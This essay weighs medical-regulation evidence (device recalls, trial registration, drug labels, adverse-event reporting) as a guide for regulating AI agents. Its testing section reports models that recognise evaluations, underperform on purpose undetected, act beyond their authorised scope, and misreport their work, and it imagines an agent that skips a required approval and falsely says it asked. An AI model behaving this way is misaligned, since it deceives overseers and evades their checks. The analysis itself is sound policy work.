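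Comparing devices within one specialty doesn't solve this. Among heart devices in Dubin's data, 33% of approved devices and 12.5% of cleared ones were recalled, but the approved group includes pacemakers and the cleared group blood pressure cuffs. Dubin and colleagues add that approved devices get more study and surveillance after they go on sale, so people are more likely to notice their faults.

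Critics of the 510(k) route have made the same mistake. In a well-known count, 80 of the 113 recalls in the most serious category from 2005 to 2009 (71%) were of devices cleared through 510(k). But nearly all devices that FDA reviews take that route, so one would expect a large majority of recalls to come from it even if it worked well. Two earlier studies did report higher recall rates for cleared devices than for approved ones, one of them 11.5 times higher. Dubin and colleagues suspect that those researchers counted every approved modification as a separate device, which would greatly inflate the number of approved devices and make their recall rate look lower than it was.

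### Closer to a fair test

A fair test of premarket review would randomly assign similar products to a strict or a lenient reviewer. Regulators don't do that, so the nearest substitute is to compare two places that reviewed similar products differently, as Europe and the United States did for years. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, in the United States the maker of a high-risk device had to show reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective, while in Europe the maker had to show that the device was likely to be safe and would perform as intended. For a device that closes a hole in the heart, performing as intended might mean closing the hole, while being effective might mean preventing strokes.

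Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) used this difference in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, which studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received Europe's CE mark from 2005 to 2010. Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues* reports that 206 of the 309 devices were approved in both Europe and the United States, and that 63% of those 206 were approved in Europe first. Devices approved first in Europe had a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls than devices approved first in the United States.

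This is the best evidence that a stricter gate lets less harm through, because the devices were of the same kinds and went on sale in the same years. It has a weakness, which is that makers chose where to apply first. A company with doubts about its device had good reason to start with the easier regulator, and then the European group would contain worse devices whatever the reviewers did. On the other hand, if weak devices stayed out of the United States because their makers expected FDA to turn them down, the strict gate was doing its job without anyone having to refuse anything. Another 103 devices in the study had a CE mark but no US approval, and some of those may be cases of exactly this. (Whether Europeans lost more from the faulty devices than they gained from getting the good ones early is a question about the cost of review.)

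Devices can also be compared within one route, by whether the maker tested them on patients. A 2025 study of AI-enabled medical devices did this. Healthcare Dive reports that of 950 devices authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, the lead author, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

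Here the selection problem might make testing look less beneficial than it is. If FDA asks for clinical data mainly when it is concerned about a device, the tested devices should be the riskier ones, yet they had fewer recalls. But *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also reports that publicly traded companies made over 90% of the recalled units. These companies may rush products out with less testing, as the researchers suggest. They may also sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

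None of this research separates the effect of review from the effect of testing, because Europe was more lenient about both. If strict review does cut recalls by half, nearly all of that reduction may come from companies finding faults in their own products during trials they would otherwise have skipped. A law that forced agent makers to test and publish the results might then do almost as well as one that gave a certifier a veto.

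### What a clean test proves

Some harm will get past any test because it is too rare. There is a simple rule for how rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and its maker runs *n* independent tests. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, take the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

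(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the trial rules out only risks of that reaction above about 1 in 1,000.

For an agent that carries out a million tasks a day, the rule gives these figures:

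| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the tests don't show that. Whether ten failures a day is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Ten wrong refunds of $40 each would cost the shop $400 a day, and it might not bother to fix them, but leaking ten customer files a day would be a scandal.

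At one cent a run, 300,000 runs would cost $3,000, which a small company could afford. A large AI company could afford the $11 million for 1.1 billion runs if the harm were bad enough, whereas no drug company could recruit a billion patients.

Another advantage of agents over drugs is that reviewers can usually tell from the log of tool calls whether the agent caused a harm. The rule of three works for a harm that wouldn't happen without the product, but many drug side effects also occur in people who don't take the drug. Suppose 1.0% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.2%. With 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, we would expect 18 heart attacks against 15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If millions of people then take the drug, it causes thousands of heart attacks.

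This bound assumes that the runs are independent. A maker that writes 300 customer complaints and runs each one a thousand times has 300,000 runs. But if the agent handles a given complaint the same way every time, the effective sample size is only 300 and the bound is 1 in 100.

The rule also assumes that the agent will fail as often in use as in the tests, which won't hold when customers are trying to cheat it. The empty-box trick might never turn up in 300,000 simulated refunds, because none of the simulated customers tries it. After release, if one customer discovers it and posts it online, thousands of people could be returning empty boxes within days. Publicizing a drug's rare side effect, by contrast, doesn't make it common.

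### Tests that resemble use

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way inside a trial and outside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, reports that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did. Six days later OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One reason it gave was that a model can show signs of recognising a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. The card also reports that the model could do badly on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to.

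Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later models always to detect tests unless OpenAI changes course. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, repeating the test won't show how the model behaves in deployment, and the 3/*n* bound won't apply there.

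One answer is to build the test from real use. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues past conversations between users and an older model. OpenAI says it pre-registered its predictions, as medical researchers do for trials, of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the results for the 13 categories in which the rate changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

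Thirteen categories is a small sample, but the gap is large and should worry anyone who plans to certify agents with a standard set of hard questions. An outside certifier may not have the company's private conversations to replay. OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats, and the predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates of bad behaviour, on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish one failure per thousand tasks from one per hundred thousand.

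These results are for chat, and agents are harder to simulate. The replay method works worst for tool use, because an agent's next action depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation. To simulate the refund agent's work, someone would have to build a copy of the order database and the payment service. The shop can replay years of real complaints from when people answered them, but those records don't show how the customers would have replied to the agent.

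OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of this sort for the company's coding agent, on more than 54,000 internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but even 54,000 runs without a flag would not rule out a failure rate of one in 18,000 tasks.

### A model that failed

Tests before release do stop some products. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The News International, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety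 tests*, 2026). It also had trouble with "scope authorization", carrying on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes trying to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

Those failures matter most for a declaration of permitted actions. A refund agent built on such a model might skip the human approval that its declaration requires for large refunds, then report that it had asked for it. Software outside the agent could block the refund, but the agent's report would still be false.

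The medical studies mostly lack cases like OpenAI's decision, in which someone caught a product before it reached the public. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what harm the model would have done. It is also better evidence about testing than about certification, because the company ran the tests and made the decision itself.

The reported failures also seem to have been common enough to find by comparing one model with another. Suppose the old model exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%. If the maker tests each on 5,000 tasks, it will see about 50 failures from the old model and 100 from the new one, a difference that is hard to miss. If the rates are 1 and 2 in 100,000, it will probably see no failures from either. Tests before release are therefore good at stopping a model that is plainly worse than the last one, but much less good at finding rare disasters.

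GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about two months. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI therefore accepted some dishonesty in a model it released, after rejecting another model partly for dishonesty. It may have had a good reason for treating them differently, but it made that decision itself. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. A start-up with one agent and three months' money left would have found it much harder to shelve the product, and an outside veto would probably make the most difference at such a company.

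## Whether a public declaration changes later conduct

An ethics committee has to approve a clinical trial before it starts, and FDA can block some trials, but the public registry records a trial's plan without judging its merits. Registration is therefore the nearest thing medicine has to a test of declaring without certification. It can change what investigators do only if they file a plan, the plan is specific enough to rule something out, somebody compares it with what they later report, and they face some consequence for departing from it. Researchers have studied all four conditions and found that the later ones are met less often than the earlier ones.

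### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Investigators registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

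Registration could have this effect because a trial measures many things. If a drug does nothing, each outcome still has a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring it by luck. With 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true figure is lower. Investigators who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can pick one that favours the drug by luck. If they have to name it beforehand, the chance that it favours the drug is only 2.5%.

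Kaplan and Irvin found signs of this. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not name a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to treat those outcomes as the main ones, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier share.

But many other things changed around 2000, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin could reject a few rival explanations. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later ones were no more likely to test a drug against an effective treatment. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made good results more common. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care may have improved, leaving new treatments less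 to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials and may have run them more strictly.

The later trials also had harder targets, but this explains very little of the fall in the success rate. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 10 of the 17 early successes were on stand-in measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, while 21 of the 25 later trials measured deaths or events such as heart attacks. Among the trials that measured deaths or events, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

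*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 very large trials and found that only 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The 8% success rate in one funder's heart trials is lower still, so those trials may be a poor guide to the size of registration's effect elsewhere. Registration probably caused some of the fall in the success rate, but nobody can tell how much from these 55 trials.

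### Getting people to file

Getting investigators to register their trials was the easy part once there was a penalty for not registering. The US registry opened in 2000, and for several years many investigators ignored it. Then a group of leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would consider only registered trials. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months. The journals had no legal power, but investigators wanted to publish in them.

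A registry entry cannot constrain investigators who file it after publishing their results, as happened with many of the pre-2000 trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied. ClinicalTrials.gov dates every entry and keeps the old versions, so an outsider can see what a plan said before the trial began.

### Vague plans and detailed ones

Economists also register their experiments, and their research provides the clearest evidence on whether a vague declaration has any effect. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result) in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals.

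P-hacking can be detected in the test statistics that journals publish. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its test statistic is above about 1.96. A researcher who gets 1.8 can drop a few odd observations, or control for age, and perhaps get 2.0. If many researchers do this, journals will contain too many results just above 1.96 and too few just below.

Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the test statistics of registered and unregistered studies. But registered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out how the researchers will analyse the data, showed significantly less p-hacking. Registration alone seems to make little difference because registrations often lack such a plan or give too little detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data.

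An economist, for example, might register a study of "the effect of cash grants on household welfare". Welfare could mean income, spending, diet or health, measured after six months or two years, in all households or only the poorest. The economist could write this entry honestly and still be free to run almost any of these tests. If the entry instead said "monthly spending, all households, twelve months after the grant", only one test would match it.

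The detailed plans were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the researchers who wrote them. Careful researchers probably write better plans and p-hack less. But they might also register more often, and registration alone showed no benefit.

Some psychology journals go further and offer a format called a Registered Report, in which reviewers must approve the plan before the study begins and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

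That gap is huge, and some of it presumably arises because reviewers send back vague plans. But the promise to publish also removes the main reason to cheat, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. So the comparison supports having somebody read a declaration before accepting it, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to that reading.

### Who compares the report with the plan

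A detailed plan does little if nobody reads it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. It compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry that the investigators had filed before the trial began. All five journals endorse a reporting standard that lets investigators change their outcomes as long as the paper discloses the change.

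Of the 67 papers, 58 (87%) broke that standard. Investigators left out 45% of the secondary outcomes they had declared. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the change, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of all the outcomes they added, they disclosed only about one in seven.

Reporting was better for the main outcomes, 76% of which appeared as declared. That fits Kaplan and Irvin's result better than the 87% does, because a large trial's main outcome is the part of the plan people are most likely to look up. Even so, Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies in which a median of 31% of trials had some discrepancy in a main outcome. Among the trials where researchers had checked the discrepancy's effect, it favoured a significant result in half.

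For each of the 58 papers, the team sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies. The letters contained no opinions about motive or harm, so the journals had little to dispute.

| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes reported as declared | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online) |
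| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. *The Lancet* published most of the team's letters, but took an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial.

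These journals had publicly committed themselves to the standard, and the team had done the checking for them. The checking was a lot of work, at between one and seven hours for each trial, or anything from 67 to 469 hours for six weeks of five journals. Much of the time went on finding outcomes that the paper described in different words from the plan. (The team changed its own plan too. It added two outcomes that weren't in its protocol, and said so in the paper, which is all the standard asks.)

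Registration let anyone who checked see when a trial had switched its outcomes. Few people checked, and when someone did, the journals mostly declined to correct the record.

### Large fines that nobody pays

US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results in the registry. Without results, nobody can compare what happened with the plan. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of these trials, and for 40.9% they had done so on time. Among the types of sponsor, the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

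Submissions rose sharply as the deadline approached, so it had some effect. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. This suggests that many results are late or missing because the sponsor has no one whose job is to file them. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some were hiding bad results.

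The pattern in Europe is similar. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, for French trials completed in 2021, 69% of the results from private-sector trials were in registries within three years, but only 21% of those from public-sector trials. European law also allows fines, but sponsors rarely receive one.

More American sponsors now eventually report their trial results. DeVito and colleagues found 36% missing in 2019. In 2026, FDA estimated that 29.6% of studies very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry, while *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. Results are still often late, even from companies with successful products. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*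 (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average study behind a drug approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year to post its results, though the law lets some sponsors wait.

A sponsor whose trial is one year overdue could owe more than $3.65 million in daily fines, but FDA has yet to impose any. Besides its eight formal notices, it sent 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026, Columbia Gorge News reported. It sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

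FDA's warnings about missing trial results seem to work. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all the preliminary warnings that FDA had sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors warned about missing results, more than 90% had since reported them, and those that did so after the warning typically took about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive a formal notice all reported within a month. FDA chose whom to warn, and there was no comparison group, but such quick reporting of overdue results suggests that the warnings prompted it.

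A letter from a sender who can't fine the recipient may do much less. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* describes how Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) pressed 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Ramachandran's, because it covers each sponsor's whole set of trials while Ramachandran's covers individual trials.

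Although a letter gets results from nine sponsors in ten, FDA sent few. The same campaigners had petitioned for at least 250 warnings a year. FDA (2024) replied that it agreed the warnings were very effective, but it refused to commit to a number. It explained that staff have to check confidential documents by hand because no algorithm can reliably identify which trials the law covers. A fine takes far more work because the agency has to assemble evidence and witnesses and offer a hearing before a judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a government board and after that to a federal court.

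In March 2026 FDA got around the first problem by emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers who probably owed trial results and leaving them to work out whether the law applied. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the agency should go further and impose fines.

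A duty to declare agents' actions could avoid some of this trouble if it were obvious who is covered. A regulator can check from the outside whether a rule applies to an agent if the rule covers "any agent that can send money". If coverage depended on confidential details of the agent's design, the regulator would have to read files to find out, as FDA's staff do.

### Drug labels and the doctors they don't bind

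A drug label is a much stronger declaration than a registered plan. The FDA has approved every use on the label, and a company that promotes other uses can face large penalties. But the label doesn't bind doctors, who often prescribe outside it.

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, studied 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001. About 21% of the uses they counted, roughly 150 million, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, had the highest off-label share, at 83%.

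The gabapentin case shows that even large penalties can be too small to deter illegal promotion. Warner-Lambert had illegally promoted the drug for conditions such as bipolar disorder. In 2004 the company, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million, roughly two months' worth of the drug's 2003 sales of about $2.7 billion.

Off-label use is also associated with more adverse events. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec, whose doctors recorded why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it. Adverse events occurred 19.7 times per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 times for approved use. After adjustment, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

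The more useful result comes from splitting the off-label uses by the evidence behind them. Uses without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate of harm than approved uses. For uses with strong evidence the rate was only 10% higher, which could easily be chance. What seems to matter is whether anybody has tested the use, rather than whether the label lists it. (Patients who get a drug off-label may also be sicker, or may have run out of approved options, and no adjustment removes that completely.)

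The label still achieves something. In Radley's figures, nearly four-fifths of use stayed within it, though doctors would presumably prescribe most epilepsy drugs for epilepsy anyway. The label also limits what a company's sales staff can say and shows doctors which uses have evidence behind them. Without its list of approved uses, researchers could not have identified departures in either of these studies.

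Labels are narrow because FDA makes the company supply evidence for each use. If the company could write its own label without that evidence, it would list every use it could think of to attract more customers. The refund shop has a similar reason to write its declaration broadly if no one reviews it. A declaration such as "May process refunds and perform related account services" takes no effort to file, would almost never turn out to be false, and covers the stray permission to change bank details.

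### What a filed list of actions would need

A law could get makers to file declarations without much difficulty, especially if it borrowed the method of the medical journals that refused to publish unregistered trials. If payment services refused calls from any agent without a declaration on file, most makers would file one within weeks. The registry would have to date each version and keep the old ones. Otherwise, a maker could add a permission on the day somebody noticed the agent using it, and appear to have declared it from the start.

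Filing alone wouldn't make the list specific. On the evidence from economics, a list that names only the agent's tools, like a phone app's list of permissions, would probably change very little. Without certifying anything, a regulator could design a form that requires the shop to state, for each tool, the largest amount, who can receive it, how many calls the agent may make in a week, and when a person must approve. A program could reject incomplete forms, but it couldn't tell that a million-dollar refund limit is far too high for a shop that sells socks, so somebody would still have to read the forms for agents that could do serious damage.

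Comparing conduct with the declared list should be much easier for agents than for trials. COMPare's researchers needed hours to decide whether a paper and a plan meant the same outcome, but a program can check a refund against a numerical limit in well under a second. The check requires the agent's logs, and a filing law doesn't by itself require anyone to keep them or hand them over. The person who finds a mismatch also needs some standing, or the shop can ignore the letter as *JAMA* did. One simple remedy is to note the mismatch on the public entry. When FDA issued its first formal notice over an unreported trial, as Ramachandran and colleagues describe, the National Institutes of Health marked the trial's registry page with a notice of the violation.

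The likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size. Suppose the shop could save 30,000 dollars a year by letting its agent skip the human approval it declared for large refunds. A fine of a million dollars with a 1% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 10,000 dollars, so the shop skips the approval. If complete logs raise the chance to 50%, a fine of only 100,000 dollars has an expected cost of 50,000 dollars, so the shop keeps the approval. A regulator that must hold a hearing for every fine will struggle to get near 50%, so it makes sense to start with automatic warnings, which are cheap and seem to have worked on sponsors.

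The law also has to put the duty to declare on the right party. Doctors prescribe off-label freely because the label is the company's commitment, not theirs. Similarly, a shop that buys a finished agent and connects it to a new payment tool is not bound by the maker's declaration, so the shop, rather than the maker, would have to declare what the agent may do with that tool.

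## Whether surveillance after release finds harm in time

Monitoring after release prevents harm only if several steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice an injury, suspect the product and report it. An analyst has to distinguish the pattern from everything else that people report. Then the maker or the regulator has to act, and users have to stop using the product. Researchers have measured how often most of these steps fail, and some fail very often, though that doesn't always matter.

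### From injury to report

Many reactions to drugs go unreported because nobody recognises them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health workers. Fifty-five had never reported a reaction, and 43 of them said they would have done so if they had noticed one. Of the 77 who had reported at least one, only 39 said they always did. People who answer a survey about reporting are probably keener to report than their colleagues, so reporting may be less common among health workers overall.

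An injury is easier to trace to the right product when it is unusual and follows quickly. RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, got its US licence in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors and parents had reported 15 infants whose bowel had folded in on itself, 12 of them within a week of a dose. Health officials suspended the vaccine that month. Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare in babies and the timing pointed to the vaccine. When a 70-year-old has a heart attack after two years on a painkiller, the doctor has no particular reason to suspect the pills.

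Software faults are also easily blamed on something else. If a program miscalculates a dose and a nurse gives it, the hospital may record a nursing error. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports to FDA about such software from 2015 to 2019, against 5.1 million for all devices. The count leaves out software built into pumps and scanners, and there are far fewer software products than physical ones, but a ratio of 1 to 24,000 still suggests underreporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* raises the same concern about the 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. A customer whose refund an AI agent wrongly refuses may likewise assume that the shop is strict about refunds.

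Even people who suspect the product usually don't report it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports with a fuller count, such as one from hospital records. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and 85% for serious reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets, would be hard to overlook, but Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

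A 6% reporting rate can be enough to reveal a harm if many people use the product. Suppose a drug injures one user in 1,000. With a million users there will be about 1,000 injuries and 60 reports, which an analyst should notice. With 10,000 users there will be about ten injuries, and more likely than not nobody will report any of them. A bigger problem is that the rate isn't stable. A newspaper story can double the number of reports even if injuries don't increase.

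Device manufacturers have less excuse for delay, because US law requires them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked 4.4 million reports that FDA received from September 2019 to the end of 2022 and found that manufacturers had filed 71% on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, two-thirds of them by more than five months, and these late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths. Another 685,094 had no valid date. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal's own summary, includes these in the "over 1.2 million" reports it says missed the deadline.

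Manufacturers were late with 22.4% of validly dated reports about the riskiest class of device and 6.9% of those about the safest. Everhart and colleagues couldn't tell why the reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers. That should make the problem easier to fix, because the FDA could warn those few companies, and its warnings to sponsors about missing trial results seem to have worked well.

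### From report to recall

FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they receive and review 2 to 4 million device reports a year, which is roughly 8,000 to 16,000 every working day. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) notes that FDA has called this kind of passive reporting inadequate because reports arrive late, incomplete or not at all.

Reports alone can't give an injury rate, so analysts often compare shares of reports instead. Suppose 20 of the 400 reports about one pump mention overheating, against 200 of 20,000 reports about other pumps. The proportional reporting ratio is

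(20 / 400) ÷ (200 / 20,000) = 5.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. The method takes little work, but it can hide a problem. If the same pump also leaks and 1,600 people report the leaks, overheating falls to 1% of its reports and the ratio drops to 1, even though the same number of pumps have overheated.

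Sometimes the manufacturer has evidence of a pattern of harm before the regulator does. Philips Respironics received thousands of reports about its breathing machines from 2010 to 2021, according to CEPR, a think tank that is very critical of FDA. Parts inside the machines were breaking down and releasing toxic material into people's lungs. FDA has since received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with a recalled breathing machine, though a report doesn't prove that the machine caused the death.

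A regulator that suspects a problem can order a study, but the study may take years. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues looked at 614 studies that drug companies had owed or promised the FDA since 2009 or 2010. Five to six years later, just over half were complete and a fifth hadn't started. A regulator that approves a product on condition that someone studies it later therefore risks a long delay before the study is done.

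The last steps are recalling the device and getting people to comply. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls from October 2019 to September 2024. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of them, and FDA found it in nearly all the rest. FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has used its power to order a device recall only four times since Congress granted it in 1990, most recently in 1992. FDA may rarely use this power because the threat of an order is enough, or because the procedure, which includes an offer of a hearing, is too slow. GAO's evidence suggests some of both. Manufacturers almost always recall a device before FDA has to insist, but officials said they can't make a manufacturer follow their advice on how to run a voluntary recall, and that switching to a compulsory one takes a lot of time and staff.

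FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It had terminated only 98 of the 350 recalls in the most serious class, and those took a median of 610 business days from start to termination, or nearly two and a half years. The typical recall in that class will take longer, because most were still open.

That figure overstates how long dangerous devices stayed in use, because much of the time went to paperwork. On average, FDA agreed that a recall was finished 263 business days after the manufacturer said it was. Subtracting those days from the average total of 632 leaves about 370 business days, or a year and a half, for the recall itself.

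FDA often lacks the staff to check whether users comply with recalls, so nobody knows very well how many do. Officials told GAO that they often don't read manufacturers' progress reports or visit hospitals to check whether recalled devices have been removed. FDA was hiring three more recall staff and had contracted for a fourth person when a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the effort. Recalled devices can also stay in use because the manufacturer hasn't told customers to stop using them. In 2022 FDA put a silicone breathing tube in its most serious recall class, but the manufacturer didn't tell customers to stop using it until July 2024. By then the manufacturer had received 77 complaints, some about brain injuries and deaths.

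Agents have their clearest advantage over drugs and devices at this last step. A maker that runs an agent on its own computers can switch off every copy in minutes, without having to write to hospitals. It can't do this for a model that customers have downloaded and run themselves.

### Rofecoxib

The best-known failure of drug surveillance involved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999. It caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, as intended.

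In March 2000 Merck learned the results of VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. The published paper reported 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 4 among those on naproxen. It left out three more in the rofecoxib group, an omission the journal later criticised. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protects the heart as aspirin does. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent at least three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

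FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001. That September, FDA warned Merck that its advertising played down the heart attacks, and in April 2002 it approved a label that mentioned them. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because of another trial, APPROVe, which was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo.

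Both warnings came from randomised trials designed to study something else. Voluntary reports contributed little, as expected with a drug that raised the rate of an already common illness.

David Graham, a safety researcher at FDA, and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham's earlier estimate was about 28,000, but it covered only heart attacks and sudden deaths, and only up to 2003. These estimates multiply a rise in risk by a background rate and by millions of patients, so a modest change in any of them changes the result a lot. Even the lowest estimate is terrible for a drug that most people could have replaced with ibuprofen.

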